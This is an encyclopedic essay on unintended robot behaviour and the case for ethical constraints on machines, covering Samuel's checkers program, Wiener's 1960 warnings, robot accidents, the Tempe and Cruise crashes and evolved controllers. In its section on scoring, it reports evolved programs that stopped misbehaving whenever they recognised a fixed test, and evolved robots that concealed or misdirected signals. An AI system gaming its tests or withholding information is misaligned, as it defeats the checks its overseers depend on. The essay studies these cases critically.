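# Unintended behaviour in robots and the case for ethical constraints on machines

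## What counts as unintended behaviour, and what an ethical constraint is

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts physically on the world. Robots sometimes behave in ways their designers did not intend, because a part breaks, a goal was badly stated, or the machine learns a way of doing its job that nobody taught it. Since at least 1960, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have argued about whether this is a reason to put ethical limits on machines, what the limits should be and who should set them. The dispute now covers factory arms, self-driving cars, household robots and weapons. Participants often misunderstand one another because "unintended" and "ethical robot" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

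### How a robot works

A robot takes in information through sensors, such as a camera or a touch switch, and acts on the world through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* therefore counts self-driving cars as robots, and adds that only a tiny share of robots look like people. The controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators. The current version of the entry gives the classic cycle as sense, model, plan, act. Some writers shorten "model, plan" to "think", which overstates what the machine does. In Human Rights Watch's report on armed robots, *Losing Humanity* (2012), "think" means only that the machine processes "if…, then…" commands.

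Engineers can write a robot's commands by hand. "If something breaks the light beam, stop the motor" is a complete rule, and whoever wrote it can explain it. Most factory robots follow scripts like this, with little sensing and no learning. The alternative is a learned controller, for which the engineer writes a measure of success and a procedure that adjusts the numbers controlling the machine as it practises.

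The checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) had both kinds of controller and was small enough to follow in detail. He built it on an IBM 704 computer. It was not a robot, since opponents entered their moves by console switch or punched card, but only the computing matters here. The program looked at least a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of board features, such as the lead in pieces or the freedom to move.

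In one version, Samuel chose four features and set their weights himself after testing different weightings against recorded master games. In the other, the program set the weights. At each move it compared its earlier score for the previous position with a new score from searching ahead. If the new score was higher, the program gave more weight to features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. It also chose which 16 features to use from a list of 38, and dropped the ones that contributed least. The lead in pieces was the only feature Samuel did not let it adjust. After eight or ten hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer.

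Anyone could still print out the learned weights, but no one could any longer explain why they had the values they did. In the first 28 games, at least twenty different features held the top weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable, unwanted

Behaviour is unintended if the designers did not aim at it. It is unforeseen if nobody predicted it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have predicted it with the knowledge and testing a careful maker would have had. It is unwanted if the designers, or the people it affects, would rather it did not happen. Behaviour can fit some of these descriptions without fitting all of them. For example, the makers of a hospital delivery robot may know that its motors will wake some patients. The noise is then unintended and unwanted, but not unforeseen.

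Samuel's learning program is a harder case, because Samuel did not foresee its moves but wanted the wins they produced. The program never learned to play conventionally, yet it soon played a good middle game. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) took such "quite unforeseen" tactics as a sign of originality. Samuel disagreed in the journal *Science* that September, arguing that, malfunctions aside, whatever intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

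That seems right for the middle game. Samuel aimed at winning and built a search to find moves for him, so the moves fall under that aim even though he could not have named any of them in advance. But the same program played weak openings, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Those failures also followed from rules Samuel had written, although he did not intend them. His reply therefore explains where a machine's behaviour comes from, but not whether anyone aimed at that behaviour, which can differ between two moves in the same game.

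In a made-up but ordinary case, a factory robot arm is supposed to stop when a sensor detects a person within reach. The sensor fails and keeps reporting that the space is empty, so the arm swings round and breaks a worker's shoulder. Nobody intended or wanted this, and nobody foresaw that the sensor would fail that day. The injury was still foreseeable, because sensors fail, and an engineer who asked beforehand what the arm would do without this one could have worked out the answer in minutes.

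When people can foresee an event, they can usually foresee only its kind, not the particular instance. Samuel could not predict a given move, but he could predict that a program that tunes its own weights would play moves he would not have chosen. The fact that nobody foresaw an accident is not much of an excuse unless nobody could have foreseen it.

### Where unintended behaviour comes from

There are at least five sources, and Samuel's paper happens to contain examples of four.

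The simplest kind is a component fault, such as the dead sensor, where the machine departs from its own design. Software can have faults too. During part of Samuel's second series of tests, a programming error disabled the step that replaced the old set of weights with an improved one. Repair fixes a fault but doesn't help with the other four kinds, because in those the machine is working exactly as built.

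A specification gap is a difference between the goal or rule a machine has and what its makers wanted. Samuel pointed out that reversing the sign on the lead in pieces would make his checkers program play to lose its pieces, and that learning would then only make it better at losing them. A subtler gap appeared in won positions. With two kings against one, every line the program examined eventually led to a win, so the score didn't favour winning sooner, and the program could keep putting off the win. Samuel fixed this by subtracting a little from the score for each move of delay. In a footnote he identified a third gap before it caused any problems. His learning procedure adjusted the score of a position to agree more closely with the score that the search returned a few moves later. A score that only counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly, since the number never changes,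 but would be useless for playing checkers. He ruled this out by requiring the score to include the lead in pieces.

Some failures appear only in unfamiliar conditions. Samuel's program assumed a competent opponent, and bad play often misled its learning until Samuel made it adjust its weights less when a position turned out better than predicted. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor imagines a program that compares dates using the last two digits of the year. It works until the end of 1999 and goes wrong the next day, though its code hasn't changed.

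An emergent strategy is a way of reaching the goal that nobody wrote and that arises from learning or evolution, like the unconventional middle game. It may be welcome or unwelcome. The last source of unintended behaviour is interaction with people or other machines. For example, two delivery robots might meet in a corridor, each following the sensible rule "step to the left wall, then to the right, until the way is clear". If they start on the same side and move in time with each other, they can block the corridor for hours, even though each would have passed every test on its own.

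Real incidents mix these. The arm's sensor had a fault, but the controller also had a specification gap because it could not distinguish a dead sensor from one that detected nobody. An investigator who stops after finding the broken sensor will miss that gap.

Misuse is distinct from unintended behaviour because its harm comes from somebody's purpose. One of Moor's examples is a home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam. The computer's designers never intended this, but the person who wrote the virus did. Remedies for misuse, such as locks, policing and punishment, are aimed at that person, whereas unintended behaviour may involve no such person.

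### What makes a limit an ethical constraint

An ethical constraint is a limit on what a machine may do, justified by what the machine's makers and users owe to people rather than by how well it performs. The answers to three questions define each constraint.

An ethical constraint may be built into the machine's hardware or software, or it may bind the maker, seller or user through a code of conduct, a standard or a law. It can forbid an act, require one, or rank the machine's aims so that the machine pursues a lower one only when a higher one is not at risk, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do. The software, a company, a professional body or a state may enforce it.

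A cash machine's daily withdrawal limit is built into the machine. It forbids an act, and the software enforces it. In a 2012 report, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. The treaty would also forbid acts, but it would bind makers and armies, and states would have to enforce it. In the same report, Human Rights Watch asked roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct, which would bind makers and which their profession would enforce.

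A constraint, unlike a goal, cannot be traded off against other things. Samuel's checkers program scored a king as one and a half ordinary pieces, so it would give up three pieces for two kings if its position improved. It could trade anything in the score this way, but it considered only legal moves, so it would never break the rules of checkers to capture more pieces. If a designer instead puts a prohibition into the score as a heavy penalty, a large enough gain will outweigh it.

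The line between an ethical constraint and an ordinary safety limit is harder to draw, because the code may be identical. An engineer might cap the force of a robot arm to protect the gearbox or to protect people standing nearby. If the factory later wants to raise the limit, fitting a stronger gearbox removes the first reason for the cap but not the second. Many safety limits are therefore also ethical constraints, because they protect people. Ethical constraints can also protect a person's freedom to choose, even when there is no accident to prevent. Moor observes that a person could justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot were quite competent to choose it.

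### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Philosophers who discuss built-in constraints usually start from Moor's classification, which sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do.

- An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. The robot jockeys that race camels in Qatar qualify, because they reduce the demand for exploited children as riders.
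- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are near the ground is one.
- An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and works out what to do when they conflict. Moor's example is hypothetical: a relief robot that decides whom to help first after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina.
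- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is an adult human.

Moor's categories include bad agents, so "ethical" is not praise here. The spam-sending computer, for example, is an implicit *unethical* agent. The borders between the categories are not sharp either. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree and that one machine can be of several kinds. The roboticist Alan Winfield adds in *How ethical is your ethical robot* that the steps between categories are very unequal. The step from impact to implicit agents is small, the step to explicit agents is much bigger, and beyond that is a "huge gulf". According to Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, most current AI applications, including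 self-driving cars, are still implicit agents, and explicit agents remain largely a research programme.

Moor thought that research should aim at explicit agents and that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) argue that implicit agents are clearly better where they are adequate, because engineers can evaluate the machine's moral choices while building it and give assurances about what it will do. They would use explicit agents only in settings too complex or unpredictable for that. If the worry is unintended behaviour, Dennis and Slavkovik seem to be right, because a machine that interprets principles for itself has more room to interpret them in ways nobody meant. But people most want to send robots into unpredictable settings, such as streets, homes and battlefields.

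### In, on and out of the loop

Another way to constrain a machine is to keep a person involved while it runs. The usual terms describe the human's position relative to a loop, the robot's cycle of sensing, computing and acting. Human Rights Watch defined them for weapons. With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. The terms now apply well beyond weapons, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, defines them more generally as direct involvement in a process, oversight of an otherwise automated process, and absence. In a factory, a robot arm might wait for a button press before each swing, run while an attendant stands by the stop button, or run all night in a locked,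 empty hall.

"On the loop" is hard to apply because a supervisor may react too slowly to prevent harm. If the arm moves at two metres a second and the attendant needs one second to notice trouble and hit the button, the arm has already travelled two metres by then. Human Rights Watch therefore classes a weapon as fully autonomous if it nominally has a supervisor but the supervision is too limited to matter. A human in the loop may also lack real control. The report cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours fully autonomous weapons, as saying that oversight is ineffective if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

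The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons has its own terms, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) compared with the loop terms. The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" includes every weapon that selects and attacks targets under human supervision, however good that supervision is. A weapon with an alert operator and a working override is therefore autonomous under the directive, but Human Rights Watch did not want to ban it.

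## How robots come to do things nobody designed

Telling a fault from a badly stated goal is fairly easy in a checkers program, but in a factory or on a street the causes are mixed, and the part of the machine that does the damage is often working properly. The records of a few accidents are detailed enough to trace the sensor readings, what the controller computed from them and what the machine did next. Experiments in simulation leave better records, because researchers can replay the whole history of a behaviour.

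### Faults that bring people within reach

In January 1979 the arm of a one-ton robot hit Robert Williams in the head and killed him at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Guinness World Records lists Williams, who was 25, as the *First human killed by a robot*. The robot fetched parts from storage racks. According to Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, workers thought it was running too slowly, and Williams climbed into a rack at somebody's request to help speed up the work. The appeal judge, Sullivan, wrote instead that Williams entered the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction.

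In both accounts, a fault in the system led him to enter a space where the arm was still moving, and the arm killed him while carrying on with its ordinary job. His family argued in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. If the family was right, there was also a specification gap, because the robot's instructions covered parts and shelves but did not account for a person among them.

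Other workers died in much the same way. Schneier and Ottenheimer recount that Kenji Urada died at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in 1981 after going to inspect a malfunctioning robot. The CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* describes a death in Michigan in July 1984, when a robot in a die-casting system pinned its 34-year-old operator against a steel pole, a safety measure meant to restrict unwanted movements of the arm. The robot then stalled and kept pressing on his chest until his heart and breathing stopped.

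After the first of these deaths, it is hard to call the later ones unforeseeable. Robots stall, and workers go to see why.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system, and one person sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system had logged no sensor or system failure, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that contributed to the crash.

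The problem was how the system predicted movement. It classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

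| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
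| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her sideways movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian. She was not near a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design did not allow for people crossing elsewhere.

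With 1.2 seconds left before the collision, the system detected an emergency and, as designed, held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no sound alerted her when it began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

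The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the pause affected the speed of impact. When the pause began, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared could not have stopped the car in time, but would have cut its speed at impact to under 20 mph if the full force had come on instantly. Because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

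The only safeguard left was the operator, and Uber had earlier cut the number of operators per car from two to one. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. But it also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people's attention drifts because they rarely have to intervene. If this is typical, the makers of a machine that depends on its operator in the last second can predict that the operator will sometimes not be watching.

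The pedestrian was foreseeable too. The strip of land between the two carriageways had brick paving that looked like a path, and four signs telling people not to cross, which suggests that people sometimes did. A later one-day count found 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road, although a concert nearby probably raised the number. Since there was no broken part to replace, Uber responded to the crash by adding two rules to the software. One kept an object's history when its class changed, and the other made the car brake hard even when braking could only lessen an impact.

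### A safety manoeuvre that did harm

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was different in that the harmful act was itself a precaution. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. A woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and she ended up in the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped less than two seconds later with her underneath.

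A twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again. Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact, so the software began to pull over to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but an error involving its map helped to trigger the manoeuvre anyway. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

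The taxi might have gone on for 100 feet, but the body of the woman under it was holding it back and making one of its wheels spin, and the software stopped the car in response to the loss of grip. The software never identified a person under the car after the impact, even though a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then.

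Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Quinn Emanuel's account emphasised the role of the Nissan, without which the crash would not have happened. Koopman accepts that this is "narrowly true" but objects that a robotaxi has to cope with other people's bad driving. The taxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It stopped tracking her continuously two seconds before hitting her. She came back into its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Immediate braking would have avoided her completely, but the taxi sped up slightly.

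Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through an event like this. They may be right about the tracking, but their case is much weaker on the pullover. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without looking. A rule against moving after a possible collision with a person until a human has checked would have applied here even without better tracking. Cruise had a rule meant to protect people, but the software applied it to a scene it had misread. Any constraint built into a robot has this weakness, because the machine can only apply a rule to the situation its sensors and software register.

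Outsiders also depend heavily on the maker to learn what happened. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) made public, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In most of those briefings, Cruise staff played a video, or tried to, and did not mention the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video. The law firm found no proof of intent to mislead. Still, anyone who saw only the first few seconds would have blamed the Nissan and missed the pullover.

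### Humanoid robots in public

There is much less reporting on accidents with humanoid robots. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), published in June, describes a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, where a Unitree G1 robot doing a spinning kick hit a kindergarten boy in the stomach after he leaned in close. He doubled over but reportedly had no serious injury. In March, another G1 had injured a child at a festival in Shanxi when it swung its arm during a dance.

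Nobody has published an investigation of the kick. Lim says such shows consist of programmed moves and that these robots are still poor at detecting and avoiding sudden changes around them. The boy's parents, however, said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not acting autonomously, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). If the moves were scripted, the robot probably did what its programmers wrote, much as the arm at Ford had done 47 years earlier, but a child was in the way. If the parents are right, the error may have been a person's. A barrier round the stage would have helped in either case.

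Even less is known about a clip that spread in September 2026, in which a humanoid robot kicks a remote control out of an engineer's hand. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports only that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed the robot, that it was supposed to mimic human movements and that it seemed to have malfunctioned. On video, a badly timed kick would look the same as a deliberate attempt to disarm the engineer.

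### What accident counts leave out

Single cases don't show how common such events are, and the available counts don't help much. Guinness World Records gives a figure of 77 robot-related incidents in the United Kingdom in 2005, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many robots were running, for how many hours and how near to people. The figure also doesn't separate incidents caused by unintended behaviour from those in which a robot moved as intended and hit a careless worker.

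Companies that test cars do record distance. Cruise said the October 2023 crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving. One injury is too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval around one injury in five million miles runs from about one per 200 million miles to slightly more than one per million miles. The count also omits injured passengers, including one hurt a few weeks before the crash when a Cruise car and a fire engine collided.

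None of these figures covers near misses or odd behaviour that hurt nobody. The best evidence on those comes from researchers who evolve robot controllers in simulation and observe how they behave.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Evolutionary search produces a controller without anyone writing it. The researcher starts with many random controllers, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The formula is the search's only guide to what the researcher wants.

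*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from more than 50 researchers whose experiments in digital evolution surprised them. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to evolve ways of moving over land, so he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures that scored best were tall and stiff, and moved by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

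Fixing the scoring formula doesn't always work the first time. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached. This sometimes favoured a tall tower that never moved. He then scored them on the height gained by the block that started nearest the ground. The search produced a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. By the new score, the creatures' jumps had improved almost tenfold, and Krcah discovered the problem only by watching them.

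In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator, which sometimes recorded it as zero. The formula scored zero force as a very gentle landing. These solutions would have been dangerous in a real landing, because the aircraft and its pilot would have taken the full force.

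Charles Ofria's experiment matters most for anyone who hopes to control machines by testing them first. He worked with small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When he randomised the inputs, the programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some fast programs passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking each line of descent in the main environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

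Mutants that happened to stay still during the test survived it, and their descendants filled the population. The programs had no plan to fool anybody, but the effect on Ofria was the same as if they had. A regulator who certifies learned controllers with a fixed test could face the same problem, at least if makers keep training until a controller passes.

Search can also find a way round a physical limit. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box around clumsily. The search found a sweeping movement that rammed the gripper against the box, forced the fingers open and left the box held firmly between them.

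Some surprising behaviour is useful. In the best-known story in the collection, a six-legged robot walked on its elbows. The researchers wanted a robot that could recover from damage in under two minutes, so they first used a simulator to build a large library of gaits. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground, including the one where no foot touched it at all, which they assumed was impossible. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The story is easy to retell as a case of cheating, but this gait met the request exactly, and a gait that needs no feet is useful in a library for broken robots. Lehman and colleagues therefore class it as a valid solution, separately from the cases of badly chosen scores.

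Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved physical robots to drive towards a light. Many of them reached it by spinning in loops, while the textbook design steers straight at the light. Although looping looks wasteful, the spinning robots still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design failed, and they got stuck in corners less often. A ban on behaviour the designers had not expected would have ruled out the better robots.

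The collection cannot show how often any of this happens, because the organisers published a "greatest hits" selection from the 90 submissions they received. They do think a mismatch between the goal researchers had in mind and the one they scored is probably the most common surprise in their field. Most of the stories also end well, because somebody checked the result in a simulator and corrected the scoring before a machine acted on it, whereas Uber was looking for its system's mistakes on a public road.

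### Robots that stopped giving away the food

In a carefully measured case from Lausanne, robots developed behaviour that nobody had programmed. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) reports that the robots evolved to suppress information, a more limited result than the popular claim that they learned to lie.

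The researchers simulated 100 groups of ten small robots. Each group searched a square arena, three metres a side, that contained a "food" source and a "poison" source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for every unit of time near the food and lost one for every unit near the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could detect with their cameras. A simple network with 33 connections controlled each robot, and a "gene" set the strength of each connection. After each generation the researchers ranked all 1,000 robots by individual score, kept the best 200, and recombined and mutated their genes to make the next 1,000. They continued for 500 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times from random starting genes.

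In one version the robots had no control over their lights, which came on at random half the time. Once robots could find the food and stay there, the blue light around it increased as more of them gathered, and newcomers evolved to head for blue. The crowd's combined light indicated where the food was, even though no single robot was signalling.

Mitri and colleagues measured how well blue light predicted where the food was. They divided each robot's view into four quadrants, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded the share of the time that the food lay in the brightest quadrant, the next brightest and so on. If p1 to p4 are those four shares, the uncertainty about where the food lies is the entropy H = −Σ p log p, which is greatest, at 1.39, when all four shares are equal. The information score is I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39, which ranges from 0 if blue light doesn't help locate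 the food to 1 if it predicts the food's quadrant perfectly.

In the main experiment, the genes also controlled the light. Information rose at first, as before, and peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. This is a weak cue, roughly what would result if the food lay in the brightest quadrant about half the time, rather than the quarter expected by chance. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted competitors by lighting up while feeding risked losing its place. Robots that stayed dark near the food scored better and left more descendants. Information fell steeply until about generation 46, and from generation 52 onwards the robots were reliably less likely to light up near food than near poison.

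The researchers expected selection to favour robots that concealed the food, and they designed the experiment to test whether it would. They found it "somewhat surprising" that the concealment stayed incomplete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time, and on average the robots were still slightly attracted to blue. Concealment stayed incomplete because it makes the light less informative. Other robots then respond to the light less, so a robot that lights up beside the food loses less by doing so. Eventually the selection pressure to stay dark is so weak that random mutation balances it.

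In this simulated experiment, the robots stopped giving off a cue that nobody had meant them to give, which is not lying, even in a loose sense. The word "deceptive" comes from an earlier study by the same laboratory, *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), which used nearly the same arena and robots. The researchers varied whether the ten robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they chose the parents of the next generation by each robot's own score or by the average score of its colony.

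When the robots were identical and selected by their colony's score, they evolved to help one another. In 12 of the 20 runs, they lit up near the food and headed for blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Being able to signal also raised scores when the robots were identical but selected individually, and when they were unrelated but selected by colony.

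Only unrelated robots selected on their own scores tended to light up far from the food. Most of their populations were still attracted to blue light, and their colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved early, when blue light still showed where robots had gathered at the food, and that lighting up elsewhere then helped a robot by drawing competitors away. They also loaded evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

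The robots' bodies and the points for food and poison were the same in all four conditions. The researchers chose the robots' companions and whose score decided which genes survived, and whether the robots informed or misled one another depended on those choices. Nobody programmed the robots to mislead, but someone who understood the set-up could have predicted the misleading signals, and the 2009 team did predict the concealment. A company that trains delivery robots to share a pavement, and rewards each one only for its own deliveries, has reason to check for similar behaviour before it sends them out.

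## Early warnings: Norbert Wiener in 1960 and Bill Joy in 2000

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a newspaper a letter that treated machines as a new branch of evolution. He pointed out that watches had descended from the "cumbrous clocks" of the thirteenth century, so mechanical species might shrink as they improved. According to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, he expected machines to rule people but treat them kindly, because they would depend on people as people depend on animals.

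In *Science* in May 1960, Wiener argued that the many people who had dismissed Butler's prediction were relying on a bad inference. They concluded that people can step in and change what a machine is doing whenever they like because, as the saying went, nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. Butler's machines had supplied only power, but newer ones also did some "thinking and communication", and Wiener thought the old assurance no longer held for them.

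### Wiener's argument

Wiener cited Samuel's checkers program as evidence that machines can exceed their designers' limits. He wrote that such programs could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and had therefore escaped the programmer's "completely effective control". Samuel gave the figure as eight or ten hours.

That phrase describes a limited loss of control. Samuel could no longer predict the program's moves or beat it, but he could still stop the computer, and he changed the program whenever it played badly. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement, but says it never lived up to its billing and created a false impression that checkers was solved. Still, the program did outplay Samuel, and Wiener needed only one example of a program that outplayed its author.

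Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he warned that they may do so only after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it.

A stop button only helps if the operator knows when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He also cited the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before finding it.

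Wiener also warned that a machine may achieve the goal it is given with results its owner did not want. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills its warehouse with bottles nobody will buy, and the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

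Wiener thought armies might well use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would have changed by then anyway. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win under those rules but destroyed the country.

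Wiener treated speed and bad goals as a single problem, but they are separate problems that do most harm in combination. When Karl Sims's simulated creatures earned high scores by falling over, the goal was wrong, but Sims had time to notice and fix it. A fast machine with the right goal doesn't need anyone to interrupt it. The bottle factory ran slowly enough that a weekly stock count would have given its owner the missing information and saved the business. At Tempe, by contrast, the car's rules for predicting movement were bad and the operator had about a second to make up for them.

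Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also wants complete obedience, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagined clever Greek slaves dominating the actions of duller Roman masters, and thought that more capable machines would bring closer the dominance of machines that Samuel Butler had foreseen. But the comparison is weak because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, whereas intelligence alone doesn't give a machine wishes that conflict with its owner's. A weaker version holds up. An owner who cannot follow a machine's reasoning can only accept its advice or refuse it blindly, and someone who usually accepts good advice will tend to stop checking it.

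Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to develop "pari passu", or in step, with what the machines could do, though he did not ask for a ban or a law. This would be a demanding ethical constraint if applied as a rule, because it would keep a machine out of any job where it could do serious damage faster than its operators could understand what it was doing. Wiener didn't specify how much understanding would be enough or who would check.

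### Samuel's refutation

In his September 1960 reply, partly reproduced by Today in Science History, Samuel insists that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He says that, except when it malfunctions, it puts out only what someone has put in, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise either believes in magic or believes that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

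This is a good answer to Butler and to the slave comparison, both of which assume that machines have purposes of their own. It also reveals a confusion in Wiener's use of fairy tales. He presented them all as stories about literal-minded magic, but the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has sworn to kill whoever frees him is hostile rather than literal-minded, and nothing in a checkers program corresponds to his hostility.

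Samuel's principle that a machine has no will and only follows instructions does not answer Wiener's bottle factory example. The factory overfills the warehouse because the owner's programmers told the machinery to make as many bottles as possible, so the principle holds but does not help the owner. The same is true of the war game. Wiener worried that people would give a machine the wrong purpose and find out too late, and a machine with no will can carry out a bad instruction very quickly. Samuel's point about instructions is also weaker than it sounds for a learning program, since he told his program how to adjust its weights but not what the weights should be.

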